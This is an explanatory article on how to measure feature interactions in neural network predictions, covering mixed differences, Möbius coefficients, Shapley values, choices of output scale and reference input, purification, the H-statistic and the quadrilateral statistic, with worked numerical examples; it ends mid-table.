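# Measuring feature interactions in neural network predictions

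## What a feature interaction is

A feature interaction is a joint effect of two or more inputs on a model's output that differs from the sum of their separate effects. The features may be columns of a table, words in a sentence or patches of an image. In a model that rates film reviews, the word "good" normally raises the score but lowers it after "not", so the effect of one word depends on another. Tsang, Enouen and Liu (2021), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction*, trace the idea to agricultural research. In the 1840s John Lawes and Joseph Gilbert ran experiments at Rothamsted that tried every combination of several factors, and in 1925 Fisher published the two-way analysis of variance, which detects an interaction between two factors by comparing group means. Researchers use those methods to look for interactions in the world. With a neural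 network, they can also ask the narrower question of whether the function it computes is a sum of separate pieces, one for each feature.

### Additivity and the mixed difference

A function with no interactions is additive, which means that one can write it as

f(x) = c + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … = c + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ)

Here c is a constant and each fᵢ, called the main effect of feature i, depends on that feature alone. A main effect can have any shape, so a function can curve sharply in every feature and still be additive. Neural additive models always have this form because they run a separate small network on each feature and add up the outputs.

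The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* gives a small example of a non-additive function, a model that predicts house prices (in thousands) from location and size.

| Location | Big | Small |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 400 | 200 |
| Bad | 250 | 150 |

Start from the small house in a bad location, at 150. A good location adds 50 and a large size adds 100, so if the effects simply added up, the big house in a good location would cost 300. The model's price is 400. The mixed difference isolates the extra amount:

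f(good, big) − f(good, small) − f(bad, big) + f(bad, small) = 400 − 200 − 250 + 150 = 100

Size adds 200 to the price in a good location and 100 in a bad one, so the two effects differ by 100. If the first price had been 300, the mixed difference would have been 0.

In *The Quadrilateral Loss*, Di Cecco (2026) takes two inputs, swaps one feature between them, and computes the mixed difference from the two originals and the two hybrids. Any additive function gives zero, because each main effect is added once and subtracted once. Conversely, if the result is zero for every pair of inputs and every choice of swapped feature, the function is additive, provided that its domain includes every combination of feature values. One nonzero result therefore establishes an interaction, but a single zero rules it out only at the four points used.

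The four predictions determine the mixed difference, but how we divide them into terms is partly a convention. If we measure from the small house in a bad location, the interaction term is 100 for the large house in a good location and zero for the other three houses. If we measure from the average price of 250, location contributes plus or minus 50, size plus or minus 75, and the interaction plus or minus 25 for every house. Both decompositions reproduce the four prices exactly. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, point out that any function with interactions has many decompositions, so we need a further rule to choose one.

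### Interaction is not correlation

If big houses tend to be in good locations, size and location are correlated in the data. This correlation doesn't affect the mixed difference, which depends only on the four predictions and not on how common each kind of house is.

König, Günther and von Luxburg (2024), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attribution*, show how easily dependence between features can be mistaken for an interaction. In their example, exam points depend on whether a student did the homework and whether the student studied for at least ten hours. Each adds 4 points regardless of the other, so there is no interaction, but 75% of students did both or neither. Either feature alone explains 9 units of the variance in points. Together they explain 12 rather than 18, because they carry some of the same information. Someone who looked only at predictive power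 might take this difference for an interaction.

They then keep the same students and change the rule, so that a student gets 7 points for doing either thing or both, and −1 for doing neither. The features now interact, with a mixed difference of 7 − 7 − 7 − 1 = −8. The variance explained by both features rises from 12 to 15, while each feature alone still explains 9. The effects of correlation and interaction on explained variance can also cancel out. König and colleagues construct one case with neither correlation nor interaction and another with both. In each case, either feature alone explains half of the variance and the pair explains all of it, so no score based only on predictive power can distinguish the two cases.

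Correlation between inputs does cause trouble earlier, when a model learns from data. Friedman and Popescu, in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008), warn that if two inputs are nearly interchangeable, a model can fit a curved effect of one of them just as well with a term that combines both. The fitted model then contains an interaction that the process behind the data lacks, so a nonzero mixed difference correctly describes the model but is misleading about that process.

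### Order

The order of an interaction is the number of features in it, so location and size form an interaction of order two. Under the definition in *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights* (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017), a group of features of any size interacts if the function cannot be written as a sum of parts that each leave out at least one member of the group. In x₁x₂ + sin(x₂ + x₃ + x₄), features 1 and 2 form an interaction of order two, and features 2, 3 and 4 form one of order three. This definition implies that three features can interact only if every pair among them does too.

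*The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) uses "order" differently, to mean the number of other features present when a pair's interaction is measured. A "high-order" interaction in that paper may therefore involve only two features.

Even low-order interactions can make a model much harder to explain. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) study the smallest set of features that, once fixed, guarantees a prediction however the other features vary within a given range. For an additive network, the number of formal checks needed to find that set grows only linearly with the number of features. They prove that with interactions the worst case becomes exponential, even if the order is at most a fixed constant, under standard assumptions about computational complexity. They recover efficient methods when the interactions are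 sparse or when the explanation must meet a stricter condition.

### Coalitions and Möbius coefficients

Real inputs have many features, and researchers usually describe their interactions with terms from cooperative game theory. Suppose we want to explain the model's prediction for the big house in a good location, with the small house in a bad location as the reference input. A coalition is a subset of features that keep their actual values while the rest take their reference values. The value function v gives the model's output for each coalition. The Möbius coefficient m of a coalition is the part of its value that its smaller subsets don't account for.

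| Coalition | House | Value | Möbius coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither feature | bad, small | 150 | 150 |
| Location | good, small | 200 | 50 |
| Size | bad, big | 250 | 100 |
| Location and size | good, big | 400 | 100 |

The general formula is an alternating sum over all subsets T of the coalition S:

m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

For a pair, the Möbius coefficient is the mixed difference. The coefficients of a coalition and all its subsets add up to the coalition's value (150 + 50 + 100 + 100 = 400). Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, note that the Möbius coefficients are the only numbers with this property. Some authors call them Harsanyi dividends. Some papers, such as *Aumann-SHAP* (2026), first subtract the reference output from every value, which sets the first row to zero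 and leaves the other coefficients unchanged.

The number of coalitions makes this difficult. Ten features have 1,024 coalitions, and a twenty-word sentence has more than a million. *Learning to Understand* (2024), which applies the method to subsets of words, proposes computing only the largest coefficients.

With three or more features, a pair's mixed difference can depend on the values of the other features. Suppose the extra 100 for a big house in a good location applied only to houses with a garden, and the reference house has none. The Möbius coefficient of location and size would then be 0, because it is computed with every other feature at its reference value, and the coefficient of all three features would be 100. But with the garden present, the mixed difference of location and size would be 100. So a pair can interact even when its Möbius coefficient is zero. Shapley interaction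 indices account for this by taking a weighted average of the mixed difference over all settings of the other features.

In *shapiq*, Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues (2024) interpret a positive mixed difference as synergy and a negative one as redundancy. Their example of synergy is latitude and longitude, which give an exact location only when combined.

### How a network creates interactions

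Each hidden unit in a network takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a nonlinear function. The weighted sum is additive, but the nonlinear function creates interactions when it acts on a sum that combines several features. The most familiar such function is ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, use ReLU(x₁ + x₂) as a minimal example because it cannot be written as a function of x₁ plus a function of x₂.

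One ReLU unit is enough for the house prices. Write location as 1 for good and 0 for bad, and size as 1 for big and 0 for small:

f = 150 + 50 · location + 100 · size + 100 · ReLU(location + size − 1)

The last term adds 100 for the big house in a good location and is zero for the other three houses. Without that term, the model would be additive.

Tsang, Cheng and Liu proved that interacting features always feed into at least one common hidden unit, because the effects of features whose paths stay separate only add up at the output. Conversely, features that share a hidden unit interact in most cases. Nearly every weight in an ordinary trained network is nonzero, so all the features appear to interact if one looks only at the connections, and one has to measure how strongly they do.

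Much of that interaction may contribute little to accuracy. Di Cecco trained small networks on California house prices with a penalty on the mixed difference. A mild penalty removed 91% of the measured interaction and raised the mean squared error by only 0.008, from 0.370. The experiment used one dataset with eight features, so the result may not hold for larger models.

### Why the second derivative misses interactions in ReLU networks

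For a smooth function, the obvious test for an interaction is the mixed partial derivative, ∂²f/∂x₁∂x₂, which measures how the slope along one feature changes as the other feature changes. *Feature-Function Curvature Analysis* (2025) treats this derivative as the mathematical definition of an interaction. The derivative is also the limit of the mixed difference divided by the product of the two step sizes, as both steps shrink to zero.

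This test fails in a ReLU network because the network is piecewise linear, made up of flat pieces that meet at kinks. In the formula above, the slopes are 50 for location and 100 for size where location + size is below 1, and 150 and 200 where it is above 1. The slopes are constant within each region, so the second derivative is zero there, and it does not exist on the line between the regions. The interaction comes entirely from the change in slope at the kink, which a derivative taken at a single point almost always misses. The mixed difference compares points on both sides of the kink and gives 100.

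Averaging a ReLU network's second derivative over many nearby points still gives zero, because the derivative is zero at each of them. *SmoothHess* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2023) points this out and instead smooths the network's output with a Gaussian blur, then estimates the second derivative of the smoothed function from ordinary gradients. *Explaining Explanations* (Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, 2020) replaces each ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, a rounded version of it. Both methods require the user to choose how much to smooth, and the result depends on that choice.

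Even in a smooth network, the second derivative can miss an interaction. Janizek and colleagues also consider a network for exclusive or (XOR), whose output is high when exactly one of two inputs is on. Their network is flat around all four data points, so the second derivative is zero at each, although the mixed difference is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2.

### One prediction, a whole dataset, and scores for single features

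The interaction of 100 is for one prediction, that of the big house in a good location. For a small house in a good location, measured from the same reference, the interaction is zero because the size hasn't changed. Measuring the interaction over a whole dataset requires combining these local values, so the result depends on the population as well as the model. For example, the average interaction is 5 if 5% of houses are both big and well located, and 50 if half of them are.

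Dataset-level scores also differ in what they combine. Fumagalli and colleagues distinguish the variance of the model's output across inputs, which reflects what the model responds to, from the reduction in prediction error, which reflects what helps it predict accurately. Friedman and Popescu's widely used H-statistic is based on variance.

Many explanation tools report only one number per feature, without either kind of interaction score. They often require these numbers to add up to the difference between the prediction and the reference output, which for the house is 400 − 150 = 250. The main effects cover 150 of it, so the remaining 100 has to go to location, size or both. The Shapley value, the best-known rule of this type, splits each Möbius coefficient equally among the features in it. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) derives this equal split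 from the formula for v. Location gets 50 + 50 = 100, and size gets 100 + 50 = 150.

The split loses information. Suppose a second model predicts a price of 150 for a house with neither feature, 250 for a good location alone, 300 for a large size alone, and 400 for both. This model is additive, with main effects of 100 and 150, so the Shapley values for the big house in a good location are the same as before. A user can't tell from these two values which model produced them. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that this ambiguity is general, and add that a feature can score zero while taking part in several interactions of opposite sign.

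Main effects and interactions can also cancel. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) gives an example from a model built of decision trees, but the XOR network is a simpler one. With both inputs off as the reference, turning both on gives Möbius coefficients of 1 for each input and −2 for their interaction. Each input's Shapley value is its own coefficient plus half the interaction, 1 − 1 = 0, the same as if neither input had changed.

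## Choosing the output, the features and the reference inputs

In the house-price example, we assumed that the output was a price, the features were location and size, and the reference input was a small house in a bad location. Changing any of these can shrink an interaction, reverse its sign or remove it, even though the network stays the same. An analyst therefore has to choose all three before running any method. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) argue that every method for dividing a prediction among its features relies on such assumptions, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting them.

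### The output scale

Many classifiers compute a score and turn it into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The score is then the log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). Suppose a classifier has two on/off features, a and b, and computes

p = σ(−4 + 3a + 3b)

Each feature adds 3 to the log-odds regardless of the other's value, so the two don't interact on that scale. The result is different on other scales, even for the same four inputs. The last row assumes that the classifier outputs "yes" when the probability exceeds 0.5.

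| Output | Neither on | One on | Both on | Mixed difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | −4 | −1 | 2 | 0 |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.36 |
| Log-probability | −4.018 | −1.313 | −0.127 | −1.52 |
| Yes/no decision | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The probability row shows synergy because the sigmoid is almost flat at −4 and steep near zero. One feature raises the probability by 0.25, and adding the other raises it by a further 0.61. If the constant were −1 instead of −4, either feature alone would bring the probability to 0.88, and the mixed difference would be −0.50. *Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on statistical models of social networks, uses the term "mechanical" for an interaction that comes only from the sigmoid's shape. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) similarly cautions that the coefficient of a product term in logistic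 regression measures interaction in the odds ratio, so the features can still interact in their effect on the probability when that coefficient is zero. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) therefore defines "no interaction" separately for probabilities, their logarithms and log-odds.

Taking the logarithm of the output changes the question from whether effects add to whether they multiply. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* that the interaction in x₁x₂ disappears after taking the logarithm, because log(x₁x₂) = log x₁ + log x₂. In the house-price model, a large size multiplies the price by 2 in a good location and by 1.67 in a bad one, so some interaction remains on a logarithmic scale. No increasing transformation can remove an interaction in which a feature's effect changes direction, as when "good" raises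 a review's score on its own but lowers it after "not". This is because a given change to a feature in an additive function always moves the output in the same direction, whatever the other features are, and an increasing transformation preserves that direction.

Log-odds suit questions about how a network combines evidence, because they leave out the final conversion to probabilities. Probabilities are better for questions about consequences, such as how much two risk factors together add to the expected number of defaults. If only the model's decision to approve or reject a loan matters, that decision may be the right output, although it doesn't show changes in the score that don't cross the threshold.

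With more than two classes, the log-odds of one class against all the others can contain an interaction even if the network's raw score for every class (its logit) is additive, because the log-odds formula combines the other classes' scores nonlinearly. Log-probabilities have the same problem. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026), the choice of output made a large difference even to scores for single tokens, the words or word pieces that a language model reads. Nguyen ranked the prompt tokens by their influence on each generated token's logit, log-probability and probability. Across 120 questions, the average rank correlations between the three rankings were only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean identical order.

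Scale also affects how easily a method finds an interaction. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, tested this on language models that return probabilities for a fixed list of answers. The prompts contained planted rules. For example, under an OR rule the model had to classify a patient as needing immediate care if a note mentioned either of two code words, while an AND rule required both. One word is enough to push the probability close to 1 under the OR rule, so the words are redundant and their interaction is negative, whereas it is positive under the AND rule.

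The analysis recovered two-word OR rules in 97.5% of evaluations with log-odds and 87.7% with probabilities. Real changes barely show in probabilities close to 1. In Delaunay's illustration, removing one of two redundant cues lowers the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 but the probability only from 0.989 to 0.943. For AND rules, probabilities did better, with 100% recovery compared with 91.1% for log-odds. Close to zero, log-odds magnify differences that hardly matter. When the probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0001, the log-odds fall by 2.3.

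Delaunay suggests first computing the mixed difference for the two words with the rest of the note removed, which gave the right sign in at least 98% of cases. The second step is to use log-odds for redundant pairs and probabilities for synergistic ones. This is a sensible way to find pairs, but the resulting numbers are on two scales and can't be ranked against each other.

### The choice of features

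Whether features interact also depends on how we define them. The function x₁x₂ is not additive in x₁ and x₂, but it is additive in their sum s and difference d, because it equals (s² − d²)/4. Similarly, a model that is additive in body mass index has an interaction between weight and height if the table has those columns instead, because the index is weight divided by the square of height.

| Feature | Usual way to remove it | What it conceals |
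|---|---|---|
| Table column | Substitute a reference value | Any combination already computed in the column |
| Word | Delete it or insert a placeholder | Interactions between the word's parts |
| Sentence | Delete it | Negation, contrast and other effects between its words |
| Image patch | Blur it or fill it with one colour | Interactions between the pixels inside it |
| Learned internal feature | Set its activation to zero or an average | Interactions in earlier layers that produced it |

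The last row refers to features that researchers extract from a network's activations, for example with a sparse autoencoder (a model trained to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few learned features).

Coarse features require much less computation. A document of 1,000 words in 50 sentences has 499,500 pairs of words but only 1,225 pairs of sentences. But every interaction inside a group becomes part of the group's main effect. If we merge location and size into a single feature, "type of house", its main effect is 250, and we can no longer see that 100 of this comes from an interaction. König and colleagues deliberately accept this in their method, which splits the features into two groups and measures only the interactions between the groups.

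Grouping can also hide interactions between features inside the group and features outside it. Suppose a garden adds an extra 40 to the price in a good location but takes 40 off the extra value of a big house. The interaction between the group "type of house" and the garden is the sum of these two Möbius coefficients and the three-way coefficient for location, size and garden. If the three-way coefficient is zero, the sum is zero too, and the garden appears not to interact with anything.

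For text, the effect of grouping words into features depends on where we divide the sentence. Fumagalli and colleagues analysed a sentiment model's score for "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable" and found strong positive interactions between "bad" and "but" and between "but" and "enjoyable". If we divided the sentence at the comma and treated each clause as one feature, we could no longer measure the interaction between "but" and "enjoyable" separately, because both words are in the second clause. The interaction between "bad" and "but" would become an interaction between the clauses.

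A word can itself be a group, since most language models split rare words and numbers, such as Delaunay's example of the blood pressure reading 68/40, into several tokens. In that study, word-level attributions differed only slightly from token-level ones, by no more than 0.03. Replacing a word with a mask placeholder, which some of the models had never seen in training, made the explanations less faithful than deleting it.

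For generated text, the analyst must also decide whether to count the model's own earlier output as a feature. When Nguyen counted it, those tokens received 29% of the total attribution and the user's question received 25%. When Nguyen held those tokens fixed and scored only the prompt, the top five prompt tokens overlapped with the top five from the first analysis by only 56% on average.

### The reference input

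Take f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1). With (0, 0) as the reference, changing one feature alone has no effect, so both main effects are 0 and the interaction is 1. With (0.5, 0.5) as the reference, the four outputs are 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 1. Each main effect is now 0.25, and the interaction is 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25. For any reference (r₁, r₂), the interaction is

(x₁ − r₁)(x₂ − r₂)

The measured interaction between two features is zero whenever either feature already has its reference value. For example, if the reference image is all black, the black parts of a photograph never change, so their measured interactions are zero.

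Sarpong and Commey list zeros, the average input, a random training example and a blurred image as common reference inputs. Each suits a different question. Comparing a house with the average one helps explain why its price is unusual, while comparing it with the cheapest helps explain what the buyer is paying for. However, the average can be an input that never occurs, such as a house with half a garden.

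An analyst can also average the interaction over many references, which can give a different result from using the average reference. For example, if the function is x₁x₂ and the input is (1, 1), the interaction is 1 with the reference (0, 0) and 0 with the reference (1, 1). If half of the references are (0, 0) and half are (1, 1), the average interaction is 0.5, but using the average reference, (0.5, 0.5), gives 0.25.

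### Fixed, marginal and conditional replacement

There are three common value functions. If x_S stands for the actual values of the features in coalition S, they are:

- Fixed baseline: v(S) = f(x_S, r), the rule used so far, with a single reference input r.
- Marginal replacement: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X)], where the other features take values from randomly chosen background examples, regardless of x_S.
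- Conditional replacement: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S], the average output over inputs that share the known values.

An exam example from König and colleagues shows how they differ. In it, homework and study each add 4 points. Half of the students do homework, half study, and 75% do both or neither. The values below are for a student who did both, with a student who did neither as the fixed baseline.

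| Value function | Nothing known | Homework known | Study known | Both known | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| Marginal | 4 | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Conditional | 4 | 7 | 7 | 8 | −2 |

Once we know that the student did the homework, the chance that they also studied rises from 50% to 75%. Conditional replacement therefore assigns homework 3 points instead of 2, and does the same for study. The interaction of −2 corrects this double counting, even though the rule is additive. A fixed baseline or marginal replacement always gives an additive function an interaction of zero. Fumagalli and colleagues derive the extra correlation terms for conditional replacement. In one of their simulations, with correlations of 0.9, a feature that the model didn't use received as large an individual effect as the features it did use.

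Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that both approaches are useful, but for different purposes. They use marginal replacement to show a rejected loan applicant what to change. They trained a model to predict defaults, ranked its features for each applicant using each approach, and set up to ten features to their average values in ranked order. The predicted risk fell much faster with the marginal ranking, because the conditional ranking also gave importance to correlated features that had little or no effect on the model's output. In a separate mortality model trained without body mass index, conditional replacement still gave importance to the index. That result is misleading about which features the model uses, but it can help an auditor who suspects that a model relies on a stand-in for a sensitive feature.

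They support conditional replacement with an example from biology. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to pick one gene from a correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional replacement ranked more of the 40 genes near the top. Both experiments used linear models, so the differences came entirely from correlation, not interactions.

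Conditional replacement also keeps the inputs realistic. Marginal replacement can produce a tiny house with six bathrooms, and the model's predicted price for it may be little more than a guess. Such inputs can also produce a spurious H-statistic. Molnar, König and colleagues (2020) warn in *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* that unrealistic inputs are especially misleading when a model relies on interactions, but add that they are the right choice for studying how a model behaves outside its data.

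Conditional replacement requires estimating how the features depend on each other, which is hard with many features, and errors in that estimate affect the result. A fixed baseline needs only one model call per coalition, while marginal and conditional replacement need many. A fixed baseline or marginal replacement is better for testing whether the network's function is additive, because correlation between features cannot by itself make the result nonzero. With either method, the interaction may still come from inputs unlike any in the data, which is worth checking.

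### Functional ANOVA and purification

The functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) decomposition splits a function into a constant, main effects and interactions for a whole population of inputs:

f(x) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ) + …

Its rule for choosing among the possible splits is that an interaction may contain only what its features' main effects cannot explain. For a pair, fᵢⱼ must therefore average to zero at every fixed value of either feature. If the features are independent, the variances of the pieces add up to the variance of the output.

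Lengerich and colleagues enforce the rule with a procedure called purification, which moves any nonzero average from the interaction into a main effect. In the house price example, the interaction starts at 100 for a big house in a good location and zero for the other three kinds of house, and we assume all four kinds are equally common.

1. The two good-location cells average 50. Move 50 into the main effect of a good location, which leaves 50 for the big house and −50 for the small one.
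2. The big-house cells now average 25 and the small-house cells −25. Move these amounts into the main effect of size.
3. The remaining interaction is 25 for the big house in a good location and the small house in a bad one, and −25 for the other two.

Centring the main effects gives the decomposition around the average price of 250 from the previous section. It does not change the predictions or the mixed difference of 100. With correlated features or higher-order interactions, the procedure takes more passes, starting with the highest order.

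Purification can assign surprisingly little to an interaction. If two features are independent and each is on half of the time, an AND rule (1 if both are on, otherwise 0) has a pure interaction of ±0.25, which accounts for only a third of the output's variance. Main effects account for the rest. If each feature is on only 10% of the time, the interaction accounts for 82% of the variance under the same rule.

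The result therefore depends on the data distribution. Lengerich and colleagues trained additive models with pairwise interactions to imitate COMPAS, a system that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They found that the sizes of the main effects, and occasionally their signs, changed with the distribution used for purification. In a model of California house prices, the unpurified interaction between latitude and longitude put the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean, and purification removed this error.

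When features are correlated, purification gives different results from conditional replacement. König and colleagues fit the best additive approximation to the function and take the remainder as the pure interaction. The exam rule is additive, so it is its own best approximation and its pure interaction is zero, whereas conditional replacement gives −2.

Lengerich and colleagues also used purification to reinterpret an earlier experiment on simulated genetic data. Wright and colleagues had generated outcomes from pairs of genetic variants under five rules and tested whether random forests, models built from many decision trees, could find the interactions. The forests seemed to do this poorly. The table gives each rule's coefficients before and after purification.

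| Rule | Original main effects | Original product term | Pure main effects | Pure interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction only | 0, 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Modifier | 0, 1 | 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Redundant | 1, 1 | −1 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.25 |
| Synergistic | 1, 1 | 1 | 1.5, 1.5 | 0.25 |
| No interaction | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |

The four interacting rules look quite different as originally written, but their interactions are equally strong, and only the "redundant" one has the opposite sign. The main effects differ more, and are three times as large under the "synergistic" rule as under "interaction only". Lengerich and colleagues conclude that the forests were better at finding an interaction when its features also had strong main effects. They recommend purifying the rules in a simulation before using it to judge what a model can learn.

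## Computing one interaction score for a whole dataset

For an AND rule with two on/off features, we could work out by hand how much of the output's variance comes from the interaction. A trained network has no formula simple enough for that, so we have to measure interactions from its predictions, as the H-statistic and the quadrilateral statistic do, or from its weights, as Neural Interaction Detection does. Each method produces a dataset-level score, a single number that summarises an interaction over many inputs.

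### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu defined the H-statistic in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*. They designed it for models made of if-then rules, but it needs only predictions, so it works for any model. It relies on partial dependence, the model's average output when we fix some features and let the rest take values from the data:

F_S(x_S) = (1/n) Σ f(x_S, other features from row i)

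This is marginal replacement with the n rows of a sample as the background data. For two features j and k, the procedure is:

1. Take the values of j and k from one row, insert them into every row of the sample, and average the predictions. Repeat for each row to get F_jk.
2. Do the same with j alone to get F_j, and with k alone to get F_k.
3. Centre all three by subtracting their averages over the sample.
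4. Subtract F_j and F_k from F_jk. The remainder is the pair's interaction at each row.
5. Divide the variance of the remainder by the variance of F_jk.

H²_jk = Σ (F_jk − F_j − F_k)² / Σ F_jk²

If the two features don't interact, F_jk is the sum of F_j and F_k, and H² is zero.

Suppose f = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, where each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The partial dependence on x₁ is x₁, because x₂ averages to zero, and likewise the partial dependence on x₂ is x₂. The remainder, x₁x₂, has a variance of 1, and f has a variance of 3, so H² = 1/3. A third of the joint effect's variance therefore comes from the interaction. For the four house prices, if all four kinds of house are equally common, the interaction of ±25 contributes 625 to a variance of 8,750, so H² is about 0.07.

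Some papers report H and others H². The difference matters for small values, since an H of 0.2 corresponds to an H² of only 0.04.

There are also versions for a single feature and for the whole model. The documentation of *hstats*, an R package that computes these scores, gives the formulas, in which f is centred and F_−j is the partial dependence on every feature except j:

H²_j = Σ (f − F_j − F_−j)² / Σ f²

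H² = Σ (f − F_1 − F_2 − … − F_p)² / Σ f²

H²_j is the share of the output's variance that comes from all interactions involving feature j, of any order. The total H² is the share that main effects don't explain. One tree-based model predicts the logarithm of about 14,000 house prices in Miami from six features, and its total H² is 0.10. One of the stronger interactions is between a house's age and its distance from the ocean. A partial dependence plot shows that age affects the price less near the ocean, which can't be seen from the score alone.

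Most of the computation goes into making predictions. Estimating one partial dependence function on n rows takes n² predictions, or 250,000 for the default sample of 500 rows in *hstats*. With 20 features, the per-feature scores need 10 million predictions, and the two-feature functions for all 190 pairs need another 47.5 million. *hstats* therefore computes the per-feature scores first and tests pairs only among the features that score highest. If it keeps about √p of the p features, five here, only ten pairs remain. The sample of 500 rows is also a compromise, and according to the documentation, the resulting estimates are not very robust.

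An H² above zero may also be noise from training. Friedman and Popescu suggested comparing it with a null distribution, and *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) describes this method for the per-feature score. The analyst generates artificial datasets that contain no interactions, fits a model to each, and computes the same statistic. If the score from the real data is no larger than these scores, it isn't evidence of an interaction in the data. This is practical for a small model but takes a lot of computation for a large network, because every artificial dataset requires a new training run.

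### False alarms from the H-statistic

The pairwise H² is a share of the pair's own joint effect, so it can be large even when that effect is negligible. Consider

f = 10x₃ + 0.01x₁x₂

with the same independent ±1 inputs. Features 1 and 2 have no main effects, so their joint effect consists entirely of the interaction, and H² is 1, the highest value it should take. But the interaction's variance is 0.0001 and the output's is about 100, so the interaction accounts for only a millionth of the output's variance.

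The problem gets worse with features that the model barely uses. Their joint partial dependence is almost flat, so the denominator is close to zero and small fluctuations in the numerator produce a high ratio. *hstats* suggests reporting the square root of the numerator's average instead. This unnormalised score is in the units of the prediction and equals 0.01 in the example. Friedman and Popescu recommended another safeguard, which is to test for interactions only among features that matter to the model overall.

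Inglis, Parnell and Hurley (2021), in *Visualizing Variable Importance and Variable Interaction Effects in Machine Learning Models*, demonstrated the problem with simulated data. They generated 1,000 observations from

y = 10 sin(πx₁x₂) + 20(x₃ − 0.5)² + 10x₄ + 5x₅ + noise

and added five more features that had no effect on y. The only interaction is between features 1 and 2. They then trained a random forest and computed H for every pair. The normalised score found the true interaction, but it also reported many strong interactions among the five irrelevant features. With the unnormalised score, most of these false alarms disappeared.

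Correlation caused a different kind of false positive. When Inglis and colleagues replaced x₅ with a mixture of x₄ and x₅ that had a correlation of about 0.92 with x₄, even the unnormalised score showed a moderate interaction between the two. They attribute it to biased partial dependence curves. However, a score based on partial dependence is exactly zero for an additive model, whatever the correlations, so the forest itself must contain an interaction between these features, even though the rule that generated the data does not. One likely cause is that the training data contained almost no cases with a high x₄ and a low x₅, so the forest's predictions there had little data behind them. Another is that a forest can't predict values beyond the range of its training data, which flattens its output at the extremes.

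A plot can help identify such cases. In a forest that predicted enrolment at 777 American colleges, the highest interaction scores were between the numbers of applications, acceptances and undergraduates. These features are highly correlated, and their joint partial dependence looked additive, so Inglis and colleagues concluded that the interactions were probably spurious. They recommend plotting the joint partial dependence of any high-scoring pair and masking the regions without data. In a model of cervical cancer risk, they first picked out a strong interaction between a patient's numbers of sexual partners and sexually transmitted diseases, but the plot for that pair was flat.

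Computing partial dependence on impossible combinations of features can push H² above 1, according to *hstats*. A value above 1 therefore suggests that the model's behaviour outside the data has distorted the score.

### The quadrilateral statistic

Di Cecco's statistic, published in July 2026, doesn't need partial dependence. It applies the swap described in the first section to feature i of two rows of data, x and x̃:

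Q_i(x, x̃) = f(x) − f(x̃_i, x_−i) − f(x_i, x̃_−i) + f(x̃)

Here x_−i stands for all the features of x except i. The score for feature i is the average of Q_i² over many random pairs of rows. Di Cecco also uses the score as a training penalty, but it can measure interactions in any trained network.

As the first section explained, Q_i is zero for every pair of inputs and every feature exactly when the function is additive, provided that every combination of feature values is a possible input. To prove that zeros everywhere imply additivity, Di Cecco chooses a fixed input c as the partner. Setting Q_i(x, c) to zero and rearranging gives

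f(x) − f(c_i, x_−i) = f(x_i, c_−i) − f(c)

The right-hand side depends only on x_i, so changing feature i from x_i to its value in c changes the output by the same amount whatever the other features are. If we change the features one at a time until x becomes c, we can write f(x) as f(c) plus a sum of terms that each depend on one feature, so f is additive.

For f = c·x₁x₂, where c is now just a number and the inputs are independent and ±1, the formula becomes

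Q₁ = c(x₁ − x̃₁)(x₂ − x̃₂)

Two random rows differ in both features a quarter of the time. When they do, Q₁ is ±4c and its square is 16c². Otherwise both are zero. The average of Q₁² is therefore 4c². For the house prices, where c is 25, the average is 2,500.

The factor of four makes the raw score larger than the interaction's variance, c². The two methods are closely related. If we averaged Q_i over all partners x̃ before squaring it, we would get the numerator of H²_j, apart from a constant. Di Cecco shows that, under marginal replacement, this average is also the sum of the Möbius coefficients of all coalitions that contain feature i and at least one other feature. The quadrilateral statistic squares Q_i before averaging. When the features are independent, its four terms contribute equally, so the score is exactly four times the variance of the interactions that involve feature i. Dividing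 the score by four times the output's variance gives H²_j.

| Function of independent ±1 inputs | Pairwise H² for features 1 and 2 | Unnormalised H | Per-feature H² for feature 1 | Quadrilateral score for feature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
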